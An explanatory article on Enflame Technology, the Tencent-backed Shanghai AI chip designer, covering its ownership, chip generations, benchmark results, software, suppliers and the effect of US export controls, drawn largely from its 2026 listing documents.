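# Enflame Technology, the Tencent-backed Chinese maker of AI chips

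## What Enflame is and what it sells

Enflame Technology (燧原科技) is a Shanghai company that designs chips for artificial intelligence and sells them on circuit boards to the owners of data centres. Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin, two chip engineers who had worked at the American firm AMD, founded it in March 2018. The internet company Tencent is its largest customer and largest single shareholder. Since September 2026 its shares have traded on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. Most of what Enflame sells now is for running AI models that are already built. Its early range included chips for building, or training, AI models, and people still often describe it as a maker of training chips.

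Most of the public detail comes from two April 2026 documents, Enflame's draft listing prospectus (*首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*) and its written answers to the stock exchange's questions (*首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告*). Enflame wrote both to win approval for the listing. The accounting firm KPMG audited the accounts, but nobody audited phrases such as "leading enterprise", so the sales figures deserve more trust than the company's descriptions of itself.

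### Founders and owners

Zhao, born in 1966, is an American citizen who studied electronic engineering at Tsinghua University and took a master's degree at Utah State. He managed chip design at the graphics company S3 and at Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment. He then spent seven years at AMD, where he was a senior director and helped set up the Chinese research centre. From 2014 to 2017 he worked for Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese semiconductor group, first running its subsidiary RDA Microelectronics and later serving as a group vice-president. Zhang, twelve years younger, studied at Fudan University and spent seven years at a Shanghai design firm and ten at AMD. Enflame credits him with leading the development of several AMD chips that reached mass production, including the main processors for Microsoft's Xbox One.

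Zhao is chairman and chief executive, and Zhang is general manager and chief operating officer. They have had an agreement to vote together since 2018. Under its latest version, if they cannot agree, Zhang decides on senior appointments, product technology and research plans, and Zhao decides on everything else, including fundraising and strategy.

Before the listing, each of the two founders owned 8.96% of the company. They also managed two partnerships that hold shares for employees, which owned another 10.21%. Together this gave them 28.14% of the votes, compared with Tencent's 20.26%. The prospectus lists the founders' holding of under 30% among the main risks. Tencent and the other large outside investors signed promises not to seek control. One of Tencent's investment managers joined the board in July 2018, four months after the company was founded.

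The other 100 or so shareholders were mostly investment funds. Summitview, a Chinese semiconductor investor, and its affiliates held 5.71%. The Chinese state's second national chip fund held 4.32%, and Meitu, which makes a popular photo-editing app, held 1.31%. Between April and August 2025, investors traded existing shares at prices that valued Enflame at 18.2 to 19.2 billion yuan. The Next Web's *Tencent-backed Enflame wins approval for an $888m IPO* gives a similar figure from the Hurun index, about $2.8 billion, as the last valuation before the listing.

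### Training and inference, GPGPU and DSA

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to turn an input into an output. Training means computing those numbers from data, as Google did to make its Gemini 3 model. Training a large model takes thousands of chips at once, and they must keep exchanging results, so the links between them matter as well as the chips. Inference means running the finished model. When somebody types a question into Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, chips in a data centre compute the reply. One reply costs very little, but a popular app produces an enormous number of them, so the cost of each reply matters a lot to buyers of inference chips.

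Enflame told the exchange that buyers of training cards want as much performance as their budget allows. They need large, fast memory, links that work reliably across thousands of cards, and very few failures. Buyers of inference cards want the lowest price that gives them enough performance for their application. For smaller models, cheaper memory and slower links are enough.

AI chips also differ in how general they are. A GPGPU, such as Nvidia's H100, is a graphics-derived processor that can be programmed for many kinds of parallel computing, including physics simulations and language models. A domain-specific architecture, or DSA, is less flexible because its designers build it around the calculations that matter for one field. Google's TPU and the chips made by Enflame and Huawei are DSAs for AI. Enflame argues that this approach gives more useful work for the same electricity and money,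 especially in inference.

GPGPUs and DSAs can both be used for training and inference. Google, for example, trained Gemini 3 on TPUs, which are DSAs. Enflame's architecture therefore did not force it to concentrate on inference. It does so because of what its customers buy and what it can make competitively.

Enflame is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, as Nvidia does. It sends the finished layout to a chip factory. Another contractor packages and tests the chips, and a third mounts them on boards and delivers the cards. Of Enflame's 838 employees at the end of 2025, 643 worked in research and development.

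### From chip to cluster

The smallest product Enflame sells is an accelerator card or module, a circuit board with (usually) one Enflame chip, its memory and its power supply. A card plugs into a standard slot in a server, much as a graphics card does in a home computer. A module does the same job but has a different shape, based on an open industry standard called OAM. The average price in 2025 was 13,198 yuan, a little under $2,000.

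Larger products build on that one:

- A server normally holds eight cards or modules, along with ordinary processors, memory, storage and network connections.
- A CloudBlazer rack, which Enflame calls a POD, is one cabinet of four to eight servers and the switches that connect them, so it usually contains 32 to 64 cards. One current model has 32 S60 inference cards, and an older, liquid-cooled one has 64 T21 training cards.
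- A cluster fills a machine room. It joins many racks to separate storage and ordinary servers, with Enflame's management software on top, and runs to a thousand cards or more.

Enflame sells its cards to a server maker, which assembles the servers and racks to Enflame's specification and sells them back. Enflame then adds its software and delivers the machines. Its programming platform, TopsRider, comes with the hardware, and the company did not sell it separately between 2023 and 2025.

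Customers choose among these products based on how much of the work they can do themselves. Large internet companies have their own data centres and engineers, so they buy cards. Local governments, telecom operators and banks more often want a complete system installed for them. A typical system customer is a contractor that buys several racks and assembles the cluster for the final owner. Only one customer, a company in Chengdu's high-tech zone, bought an entire cluster from Enflame in those three years.

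Racks and clusters fell from 56% of revenue from Enflame's main business in 2024 to 13% in 2025, while cards and modules rose from 43% to 87%. Enflame says it put the big internet customers first because it was short of stock, staff and cash. It also arranged for some computing centres that were slow to pay to return their third-generation cards, since demand for the cards was strong elsewhere.

### Four generations

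Enflame calls its chips Suisi (邃思). It counts five chips across four generations, because the second generation had one chip for training and another for inference. In the names of the early CloudBlazer cards, T stands for training, i stands for inference, and the x covers several models.

| Generation | Chip | Released | Card or module | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Suisi 1.0 | 2019 | T1x and i1x | Training (T1x), inference (i1x) |
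| Second | Suisi 2.0 | 2021 | T2x | Training |
| Second | Suisi 2.5 | 2021 | i2x | Inference |
| Third | Suisi 320 | 2024 | S60 | Inference |
| Fourth | Suisi 400 | 2025; mass production still ahead in April 2026 | L600 | Training and inference |

The gap between 2021 and 2024 was expensive for Enflame. It had designed its second generation mainly for smaller image and language models, but ChatGPT's success in 2023 moved demand to large language models, for which those chips had too little memory and computing power. At the end of that year, Enflame wrote down its second-generation inventory by 126 million yuan, about 40% of its 2023 revenue. It aimed the S60 at both large language models and the models that select recommendations, advertisements and search results.

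Enflame is returning to training with the L600. It has designed two systems that use this module: an eight-module server called the OGX400, and a supernode that links 32 or 64 modules closely enough for them to work almost as one machine. Neither system had produced much revenue by the end of 2025.

### Why "training chip maker" is the wrong label

The label has some basis in the first two generations, though even the first chip went into inference cards as well as training cards. It does not fit Enflame's sales, because inference products accounted for more than 80% of its revenue from cards and modules from 2023 to 2025.

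That figure comes from a passage explaining why Enflame's gross margin on cards and modules was 33% in 2025, while the Chinese rivals it compares itself with averaged about 55%. It attributes the gap to those rivals earning more than half of their card revenue from training or combined products, which sell for higher prices. Enflame had a motive to stress this, because a less flattering explanation would be weak bargaining power.

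Still, the product list supports the claim even without the evidence from margins. Enflame's card sales in 2025 were mainly third-generation, and the only third-generation card is the S60, an inference card. The L600 had not yet entered mass production. Training and combined products can therefore have made up only a small part of card revenue that year, probably well below the 20% that the three-year figure allows. Enflame also told the exchange that the great majority of the cards it had supplied to Tencent were used for inference.

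Enflame says it deliberately put inference before training because inference products reach paying customers sooner, and the income helps fund the slower work on training. Enflame and a customer have used fourth-generation hardware to train several models in Alibaba's Qwen family and small and medium-sized versions of Tencent's Hunyuan. According to Enflame, foreign chips still dominate the training of the largest models, those with a trillion parameters or more.

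### A small share of a very large market

Enflame sold 66,330 cards and modules in 2025, including those inside racks and clusters, up from 38,045 in 2024 and 24,661 in 2023. The research firm IDC put total shipments in China in 2025 at about 4 million, which gives Enflame a 1.7% share. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million, or 55%, and AMD had about 4%. Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei, accounted for the remaining 41% or so. Cambricon, an older Chinese designer of AI chips, had about 2.9%, and MetaX, a younger one, was roughly level with Enflame.

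Some reports give Enflame's share as 1.4%, which is most likely the figure for 2024. Enflame's 38,045 cards that year would be 1.4% of a market of about 2.7 million, and the first version of the listing application evidently used 2024 data. In its February 2026 questions about that version, the exchange cited a share of about 70% for Nvidia in China, well above the 55% for 2025.

Enflame says it is near the front among the other domestic suppliers. That is defensible by number of units, although its cards made up only about 4% of those from Chinese companies. Its position is much weaker by revenue, because the S60 is a cheap card. Enflame's card and module revenue in 2025 was 856 million yuan, roughly 0.25% of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips and cards, which the consultancy CIC estimated at 334 billion yuan. The two shares rest on different firms' estimates, so the comparison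 is rough, but that alone can't explain such a wide gap.

The Next Web counts Enflame among China's "four little dragons", a group of AI chip start-ups that also includes Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren. Enflame had the lowest revenue of the four in 2025, at 990 million yuan. Biren took in 1.04 billion, Moore Threads 1.51 billion and MetaX 1.64 billion, though Moore Threads and MetaX also make graphics chips.

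## How the chips and software work, and how fast they are

An Enflame chip consists mainly of identical programmable cores, which the company calls GCU-CARE, with memory beside them and connections to other chips. Liu and Feng (2021) described the first version in *AI Compute Chip from Enflame* at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip designers. Each core contained 256 small arithmetic units. Each clock cycle, a unit could multiply two 32-bit numbers and add the product to a running total, or do the same for four pairs of 16-bit numbers. Neural networks spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which consists of many such steps and usually needs only 16-bit precision. With 32 cores, the chip reached 20 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) in the 32-bit format, FP32, and 80 in the 16-bit format, FP16.

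Forty data-transfer engines fetched and rearranged numbers while the cores calculated, so the cores spent less time waiting. The cores also used less power when processing zeros, which are common in neural networks. A core's power use fell by at least a third when half the numbers were zero.

The cores run Enflame's own instruction set, and programmers can write new algorithms for them after the chip is made, so it stays usable when new kinds of model appear. New algorithms cannot raise the chip's maximum speed, which the hardware fixes, and this limit proved important for Enflame's second generation.

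### What each generation changed

The second generation had 24 cores instead of 32 but twice the total computing power, so each core was roughly 2.7 times as powerful. ServeTheHome's *Enflame DTU 1.0 AI Compute Chip at Hot Chips 33* reported that the new chip's memory had three times the bandwidth and four times the capacity of the first chip's. Bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, had often limited how fast the first chip's cores could work.

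Enflame developed this generation between January 2020 and April 2021, before demand moved to transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model. The chips could run transformers, but Enflame told the exchange that software tuning could not make them fast enough for real use. At the end of 2023, with a replacement due the next year, Enflame took a 126 million yuan write-down on stock that no customer had ordered. This left the company's inventory on the books at 39% of its cost.

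Enflame thinks a repeat is much less likely because the field has narrowed from hundreds of basic models to about ten, all of them transformers. That is reasonable for the basic design, but transformers have kept changing in ways that matter to chip designers. For example, the number formats they use have changed, and the S60 already lacks one of the newer ones.

For the third generation, Enflame put two pieces of silicon, called dies or chiplets, in one package and joined them with a fast internal link. Two medium-sized dies are easier to make without defects than one very large one. TechInsights' *Enflame S60 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026), based on a teardown of the card, independently confirms that the S60 uses a compute chiplet. The chip again has 24 cores, each more powerful than before. Enflame also switched from HBM memory to the cheaper GDDR6, which lowered the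 card's price but reduced its bandwidth.

Enflame must have settled most of the S60's hardware before the surge in demand that made the chip's predecessor obsolete. The company says its third generation was almost fully developed, and entering the last stage before trial manufacture, in December 2022. ChatGPT had come out only at the end of November. These dates don't quite fit Enflame's presentation of the S60 as its answer to large language models.

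The fourth-generation L600 looks much more like a chip for large language models. It supports FP8, an 8-bit number format that takes half the memory of FP16 and allows faster arithmetic. It also has hardware multithreading, so a core can switch to another task while it waits for data. New instructions load or multiply a whole block of a matrix at once, which programmers previously had to spell out step by step.

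Enflame was still developing the fifth generation in April 2026. It plans to add FP4, which halves the size of each number again, and SIMT, the programming style of Nvidia's GPUs. In SIMT, a programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the hardware runs them on many pieces of data in parallel. Nvidia has moved the other way, adding units for AI arithmetic (Tensor Cores) to its GPUs. As Enflame acknowledges, DSAs and GPGPUs are therefore less distinct than their names suggest.

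### Why prompts need arithmetic and replies need bandwidth

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a user sends a prompt, all its tokens are available at once. The chip can read a parameter from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic sets the pace. The reply is different, because each new token depends on the one before it. To produce a single token, the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses, and it does very little arithmetic with each. Memory bandwidth then sets the pace, and for one user the ceiling is easy to work out:

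tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters read for each token

*燧原S60测试报告* ("Enflame S60 Test Report"), by the Chinese network equipment maker Ruijie, lists the S60 as having 48 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 672 GB per second. Ruijie ran Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters, in FP16, which uses two bytes per parameter, so the model takes up about 14 GB. The chip has to read the whole model from memory to generate each token, which limits it to 48 tokens per second (672 ÷ 14). Ruijie measured 48.9 milliseconds per token, or about 20 tokens per second, a little over 40% of that limit.

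The prompt in that test was 8,192 tokens long. Processing it takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 115 trillion in all. Ruijie lists the S60's peak speed as 392 TFLOPS in FP16, though with a question mark after the number. Processing the prompt took 1.5 seconds, compared with the 0.3 seconds it would take at that peak speed.

In Ruijie's test, handling eight requests at once raised total output only from 18 to 33 tokens per second and tripled the time per token to 148 milliseconds. Serving several users together should increase total output much more when generating replies, since each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every user.

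These results are poor, but the software was very new. Ruijie used a build from about August 2024, two months after the S60 entered mass production, and a setting that runs operators one at a time without some common optimisations. The results are better evidence of how TopsRider performed in 2024 than of what the card can do today.

Ruijie also compared the S60 with Nvidia's V100, a card from 2017, on separate pieces of a language model. The S60's rated arithmetic speed is 3.5 times the V100's, but it was slower on seven of the pieces, and about ten times slower on one, a routine called RMSNorm that rescales numbers between layers. Such routines do little arithmetic, so their speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is higher on the V100, at 900 GB per second. That would explain a gap of about a third, so most of the tenfold gap must come from badly optimised software. The pieces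 came from a training job, and Enflame did not build the S60 for training, but language models also use RMSNorm in inference.

### Published speeds, and the missing ones

The table below compares Enflame's cards with some of the foreign cards that Enflame listed for the exchange. The T10 and T11 figures come from Liu and Feng, and the S60 figures come from Ruijie. The L600's memory figures come from TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chip Unicorns Enflame, MetaX Unveil Next-Gen Chips* (2025), which relays Chinese press reports. A dash means none of these sources gives a number.

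| Card | FP16 speed (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Link speed per card (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enflame T10 / T11 | 80 | HBM2 | 0.5 | 225 / 300 | 200 |
| Enflame S60 | 392 (uncertain) | 48 GB GDDR6 | 0.7 | 300 | – |
| Enflame L600 | – | 144 GB | 3.6 | – | slightly under 900 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 GB HBM2e | 2.0 | 400 | 600 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB HBM3 | 4.0 | 400 | 900 |
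| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 | 700 | 900 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 192 GB HBM3 | 5.3 | 750 | 896 |

Most of the figures available for the second generation are ratios to the first. One of them, three times the first chip's bandwidth, would be about 1.5 TB per second, more than twice the bandwidth of the later S60. DIGITIMES's *China-based Enflame releases new-generation AI inference acceleration card* describes the 2021 i-series chip as comparable with GPUs made on a more advanced process, but gives no measurements.

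If the figure of 392 TFLOPS is right, the S60 does more arithmetic per watt than an A100 and slightly less than an H100. Its memory is far slower than either card's, so the S60 suits work with long inputs and short outputs, or models small enough that the ceiling on reply speed doesn't matter much. The L600 removes most of that weakness. Its ceiling for the 7-billion-parameter model above would be about 257 tokens per second, five times the S60's and only 10% below the H20's.

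The L600's computing speed is much harder to judge. Enflame gave the exchange full specifications for six Nvidia and AMD cards, but said only that its own S60 and L600 are at a leading level in China for their types. The comparison includes no other Chinese cards, so readers can't use it to check that claim. Without the L600's speed and power consumption, outsiders also can't test Enflame's main argument for its architecture, that it gets more useful work out of the same electricity. Enflame concedes that the most advanced foreign cards are ahead in computing density and energy efficiency, and blames its limited access to manufacturing technology.

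Other Chinese suppliers have disclosed more about some of their products. For instance, Leitech reports that Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 has 144 GB of memory, the same as the L600.

### Links and supernodes

Many models are too big for one card, so engineers split them across several. The cards then have to exchange partial results for every token, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Enflame's GCU-LARE links chips directly instead of through the slower PCIe slots that connect cards to a server's motherboard.

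In the first generation, GCU-LARE links joined eight cards in a server, and cables extended them to 64 cards in a rack. The delay was under a microsecond. Adding cards brought less than proportional gains in Liu and Feng's results for larger training jobs, where 160 cards did the work of about 131 running perfectly in parallel. ServeTheHome noted that the links were not cache-coherent, meaning one chip did not automatically see changes another had made to shared data. So software had to manage the copying.

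The second generation linked 4 to 16 cards and supported combining different ways of splitting a job across them, which large language models need. For the third generation, Enflame mainly describes the link between the two dies, a faster PCIe connection and the use of ordinary network cards to build clusters. These are adequate for an inference card that mostly runs models small enough for one server.

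Fourth-generation GCU-LARE connects up to 128 cards directly to network switches, so any card can reach any other without passing data through its neighbours. Enflame says the link speed of Nvidia's Hopper cards, such as the H100, is "slightly" above its own. The L600 figure in the table comes from this comparison.

Enflame's two supernodes, the ESL32 and ESL64, use these links to connect 32 or 64 L600 modules inside one cabinet. An ESL64 has about 9.2 TB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB in FP8, which would nearly fill an eight-module server but leaves about 8 TB of an ESL64 free for the working data of many users. By April 2026 Enflame had delivered a sample ESL64 to an important customer. Enflame said the system's speed on DeepSeek's models was leading in China, but again gave no figure. Enflame's customers have to contribute networking and deployment technology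 to these systems, whereas Nvidia makes its own processors, switches and network equipment.

Competitors already offer larger systems. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reported from a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 that Huawei had exhibited a supernode with 1,024 cards and a million TFLOPS in FP8. Leitech saw Alibaba's 128-card supernode at the same event. Nvidia was already shipping its 72-card NVL72 in large numbers. For its next generation, the fifth, Enflame plans links that let one chip read another's memory directly and supernodes of about a thousand cards, which would only match the size of the system Huawei had already exhibited. Card counts are only a rough guide, since the cards differ in speed.

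### Moving a program from CUDA to TopsRider

Most AI developers never write code for a particular chip. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks a model into operators and calls a ready-made routine for each. Those routines come from CUDA's libraries on an Nvidia card and from TopsRider on an Enflame card. TopsRider has about 1,600 optimised operators, a compiler that turns them into machine code, and a driver that passes the work to the chip.

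When TopsRider has every operator a program needs, moving the program from Nvidia's chips to Enflame's is simple. Ruijie added one line to import Enflame's PyTorch extension, `torch_gcu`, and changed the device name from "cuda" to "gcu". Code written directly in CUDA takes more work because a developer must convert it to Enflame's own version of C++, which Enflame describes as similar enough to CUDA that programmers can keep their habits.

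A missing operator can also stop a program. The software Ruijie tested could not convert complex numbers, which the test program used in a step that encodes the order of a language model's tokens. Enflame's support engineer had no fix at the time, so Ruijie left that step out. The software also could not run models compressed with GPTQ, a popular method for shrinking parameters to about 4 bits each.

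Support has since improved. PaddlePaddle's *使用 FastDeploy 在燧原 S60 上运行 ERNIE 4.5 系列模型*, a guide to Baidu's AI framework, explains how to run a 300-billion-parameter model on eight S60s with 4-bit parameters. The parameters take up about 150 GB of the cards' combined 384 GB; in FP16 the model would not fit. The guide says users can move inference jobs from a GPU without changing them, which works because engineers had already adapted the framework and model to the card. In the guide's sample run, the system answered 95.6% of 1,319 school maths problems correctly. The run took 3.7 hours with eight questions running at a time, so it is better evidence of accuracy than of speed.

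Enflame told the exchange that one person can move a CUDA application of medium complexity to its chips in one day. Its main example is an AI feature for changing clothes in 美颜相机. Enflame does not name the developer, and the phrase can mean any beauty-camera app, but it is also the Chinese name of BeautyCam, an app owned by Enflame's shareholder Meitu. If Enflame means BeautyCam, the example comes from a company that has a stake in Enflame's success and probably unusually good access to its engineers.

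Enflame's one-day claim is believable for an ordinary PyTorch program whose operators Enflame already supports, as Ruijie's two small edits show. But Enflame does not define "medium complexity" or say whether the day includes testing and tuning. It says elsewhere that internet applications need specific adaptation on any AI chip, or they may run slowly and unreliably. One day is more likely the time to get a program running than to get it running well. Moore Threads, whose chips are compatible with CUDA, also claims one day, so the figure doesn't distinguish Enflame from that competitor.

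Enflame's counts of supported software also deserve some caution. In its February 2026 questions, which were based on the first application, the exchange cited more than 400 models and 100 uses. In its April answer, Enflame gave nearly 1,000 models and more than 300 uses without explaining the increase.

### Should a Chinese chip be compatible with CUDA?

Moore Threads and MetaX designed their software to run CUDA programs with few or no changes. Enflame refused to do this, for technical and political reasons. Nvidia keeps changing CUDA and does not publish its source code, so any new version can break a competitor's compatibility. A faithful copy also reproduces CUDA's bugs and may not use a different chip's hardware well. Politically, Enflame believes every compatible chip strengthens Nvidia's monopoly, which Chinese buyers want to escape.

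It adds that compatibility matters less than it used to. A few transformer models now underlie most applications, so a supplier that optimises those covers much of the market. Large buyers of inference want routines tuned to their own workloads anyway, and even Nvidia has to write many of those from scratch.

The argument for compatibility with CUDA is that so much software already exists for it. Enflame itself says CUDA has 20 years of development behind it, more than 4 million developers and over 4,000 supported models. Moore Threads claims to support more than 6,000 CUDA applications. A company with a few engineers and an unusual program would much rather run it unchanged than wait for a missing operator to be added. Researchers who invent new methods have the same problem, because they often write new routines, usually for CUDA first.

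Enflame's reasoning fits a customer like Tencent, which runs a limited number of models on a huge scale and can justify tuning each one, but it is much weaker for small buyers. Enflame seems to recognise this, since it advertises TopsRider as familiar to CUDA programmers and plans GPU-style threading for its next chip.

### The training record

Training is a harder test of the links and software than inference, because one failure can interrupt thousands of cards. Enflame says it worked with a customer on pre-training of Qwen and the smaller Hunyuan models. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. On Qwen models, they also did fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages that adjust a model's behaviour.

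Enflame does not say how many parameters these models have, how many modules it used, how long the work took or how the results compared with training on Nvidia cards. The work shows that the L600 can train a model from scratch, but not that this makes economic sense or that the system stays reliable at the scale of the largest models.

Enflame attributes the dominance of foreign chips at that scale to Chinese training cards lagging in speed, interconnect, reliability and software. In April 2026 it was preparing a training cluster of 10,000 fourth-generation cards with a customer. It had already built a cluster of that size in Qingyang, but for inference.

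## Who makes the chips, and what could stop supply

An Enflame card takes eight to ten months to make and passes through at least three other companies' factories. Enflame told the stock exchange which firms assemble its boards, but for most of the earlier steps, which US export rules affect more, it gave only labels such as "Supplier C".

### From design files to a finished card

Engineers design chips with EDA software, which turns their description of the circuits into a layout and checks it for errors. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry. Enflame, for example, licenses an Arm processor and the circuits for PCIe and Ethernet connections. It describes two of the licensors it added in 2025 as well-known international companies.

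A chip factory, or foundry, then prints the layout on discs of silicon called wafers, starting with a trial batch. A packaging company cuts the wafers into dies, mounts each die on a base that carries its electrical connections, and tests the result. Most of this packaging and testing goes to Supplier E, which Enflame paid 69 million yuan in 2024 and 43 million in 2025. A smaller share, worth 18 million yuan in 2025, goes to a Tongfu Microelectronics plant in Suzhou that once belonged to AMD.

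Packaging has varied with the type of memory. For the second-generation chips, a contractor had to mount the HBM right beside the computing die, using an expensive method called 2.5D packaging. The S60's two-die package is cheaper. The L600 needs a more advanced package, and Enflame warns that capacity for it is tight and the price uncertain.

Shennan Circuits and Tiantong Jingdian assemble Enflame's boards. In 2025 Enflame paid 96 million yuan to Shennan, which the state aircraft group AVIC controls, and 65 million to Tiantong. It paid for work on 76,000 boards that year, at about 2,145 yuan each. Board work, including the parts the contractors buy, made up 28% of the cost of Enflame's cards and modules, compared with 16% for packaging and testing and 53% for wafers and memory.

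### Which foundry made each generation

The American foundry GlobalFoundries made Enflame's first chip on a 12-nanometre process, and the two companies announced it in December 2019. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean more transistors in the same area.) The second generation also used a 12-nanometre process. GlobalFoundries probably made that one too, but Enflame's 2026 answers don't name the foundry.

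TechInsights examined the compute chiplet in Enflame's third-generation chip, the S60, and found that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had manufactured it on a version of its N6 process. N6 is a refinement of TSMC's 7-nanometre technology.

Enflame says Supplier C makes the wafers for its third-generation chips. It began working with Supplier C in 2023, citing the supplier's leading yield and capacity, and paid it 126 million yuan that year and 520 million in 2024. In April 2026, Enflame said Supplier C was still making most of the third generation. Supplier C is therefore very likely TSMC or a firm that resells TSMC's wafers, but this is an inference from two separate sources, and Enflame has not confirmed it.

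The design that TSMC received may have been weakened. Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024) summarises a Reuters report that Enflame and its rival MetaX submitted less powerful designs to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with US restrictions. Reuters relied on unnamed sources. Neither chipmaker responded to it, and TSMC declined to discuss individual customers. The timing fits the S60, which entered mass production in mid-2024, but the summary does not name a chip.

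Nobody has publicly identified the L600's foundry. Enflame sent the design for trial manufacture in the second half of 2024 and had the first wafers back that December. It expected mass production in the second half of 2026. In 2024 Enflame paid Supplier C at least 70 million yuan more than it spent on wafers from all sources, so Supplier C was also selling it services, which could include trial manufacture. But that work could have been for the S60, which was revised at about the same time, so the payments don't establish that Supplier C made the L600.

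### One year of heavy buying

Enflame bought most of the S60's wafers in a single year. The figures below are in millions of yuan and come from its answers to the exchange.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers bought | 25 | 450 | 50 |
| Type A memory bought | 35 | 268 | 208 |
| Type B memory bought | 2 | 172 | 222 |
| Wafers in stock at year-end | 16 | 155 | 67 |
| Memory in stock at year-end | 11 | 370 | 596 |

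Enflame spent much less on wafers in 2025, mainly because it bought roughly an eighth as many as the year before. The price per wafer fell by only about 5%. Enflame still sold far more cards, because most of them came from wafers it had bought in 2023 and 2024.

Without new wafers, Enflame would have run out of the S60 around August 2026 at the 2025 rate of sales. At the end of 2025 it had 184 million yuan of third-generation cards and part-finished goods less than a year old. This was roughly four months' supply, since the third-generation cards it sold during 2025 had cost about 554 million yuan to make. Its 67 million yuan of unused wafers would have lasted a little over three months more, assuming each card needs about 3,500 yuan of wafers, as Enflame's past spending and output imply.

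This is a rough estimate, and growing sales would bring the date forward. Orders for the third generation already exceeded Enflame's stock of finished and partly finished chips, and the company said it needed to start new production to fill them. It had also paid suppliers in advance for 2026 capacity, so it evidently expected more wafers.

A stockpile of that size gives Enflame enough time to wait for a delayed batch, but not to change foundries. A layout made for TSMC's N6 process won't work on another company's production line, so engineers would have to redo much of the physical design and test a trial batch before the usual eight to ten months of production could begin.

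Inventory also loses value when the product changes. By the end of 2025 Enflame had written off nearly all of its remaining inventory of the first mass-produced version of its third-generation chip, about 33 million yuan, because that version mainly supported older kinds of AI model. In 2024 it also bought one brand of memory that did not suit the S60's design, and it had to change the design in 2025 before it could use that memory.

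### Memory from small trading companies

Enflame doesn't say what memory types A and B are. Type A is almost certainly HBM, because Enflame began buying a faster and much more expensive version of it in 2024 for the L600. Type B is probably the S60's GDDR6. Little of the L600's memory can have gone into products yet, which explains why Enflame's stock of memory kept growing while its stock of wafers shrank.

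Enflame's largest supplier in 2025 was Supplier A, a memory trader. Enflame paid it 208 million yuan, or 22% of Enflame's total purchases. Enflame spent almost exactly that amount on type A memory that year, so Supplier A probably provided nearly all of it.

Suppliers A and D, both memory traders, each have registered capital of HK$10,000, about US$1,300. Supplier D received 92 million yuan in 2024 and 101 million in 2025. A third trader, with capital of 1,000 Singapore dollars, began selling to Enflame in the year it was founded. Hong Kong sets no minimum for a company's capital, and tiny amounts are common there, so registered capital is a poor guide to how much business a trader can finance.

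The exchange asked Enflame to explain its dealings with suppliers whose sales to Enflame exceeded their capital. Enflame answered that Supplier A could deliver promptly and reliably at a good price. It said it had turned to Supplier D in 2024 because a memory manufacturer could not supply enough. The average price of type A memory fell by a quarter in 2025, which is consistent with the explanation. CITIC Securities, the bank sponsoring the listing, and KPMG reviewed the suppliers and judged the dealings reasonable. Enflame says it has no undisclosed connection with any of its main suppliers.

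This arrangement is vulnerable because traders don't make memory and can deliver it only while somebody sells it to them. Enflame does not identify the manufacturer behind Supplier A.

### What the US rules restrict

US law affects Enflame's suppliers outside the United States because they depend on American technology. TSMC, for instance, uses machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, and *Further Chip Restrictions on China* points out that it must therefore follow US export rules.

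The central US export rule limits computing speed. US officials score a chip by multiplying its peak speed in TFLOPS by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export licence. Many chips that score between 1,600 and 4,800 also need one, depending on how much silicon they use, and the practical ceiling for most designs is 2,400. Nvidia's H20, at 148 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, scores 2,368. *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, says that licences for chips over the threshold are generally not available for China.

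By the same calculation, an S60 running at the 392 TFLOPS that Ruijie listed would score 6,272, which seems too high for a design weakened to meet the limit. Ruijie's uncertain figure may be the speed for a smaller number format, or the weakened design may have been for a different chip.

A second set of rules requires foundries to check the chips they make. In November 2024, TSMC stopped producing advanced AI chips for Chinese customers on US orders. In January 2025, the US told foundries to presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or below exceeds the speed limit. The main way for a Chinese designer to overcome that presumption is to have the foundry or an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

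Enflame's wafer purchases collapsed just after TSMC's halt. Enflame says it was using up its stock, but the halt could also be a cause, since a company that expected one would have stocked up beforehand. If Supplier C is TSMC, the halt cannot have permanently ended production of the S60, because Enflame reported in April 2026 that production at Supplier C was continuing. Enflame also said it faced no restrictions on buying what it needed for its current main product.

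HBM matters more for the L600. TechPowerUp reported that a US package of restrictions in December 2024, aimed at about 140 companies, also blocked deliveries of high-performance memory to China. Enflame had already begun stockpiling for the L600 by then. It doesn't disclose who made the memory it bought afterwards, or when and where, so its accounts can't show how the rule affected those purchases.

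Enflame also depends on chip design (EDA) software, and must keep renewing its licences, which usually last one to three years. In May 2025 the US began requiring export licences for sales of such software to China, then dropped the requirement in July. Schneier on Security's *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance* mentions a $95 million penalty against Cadence, one of the main EDA companies, for breaking export controls on its technology. The same article argues that the US agency responsible for these controls lacks the staff and money to enforce them properly.

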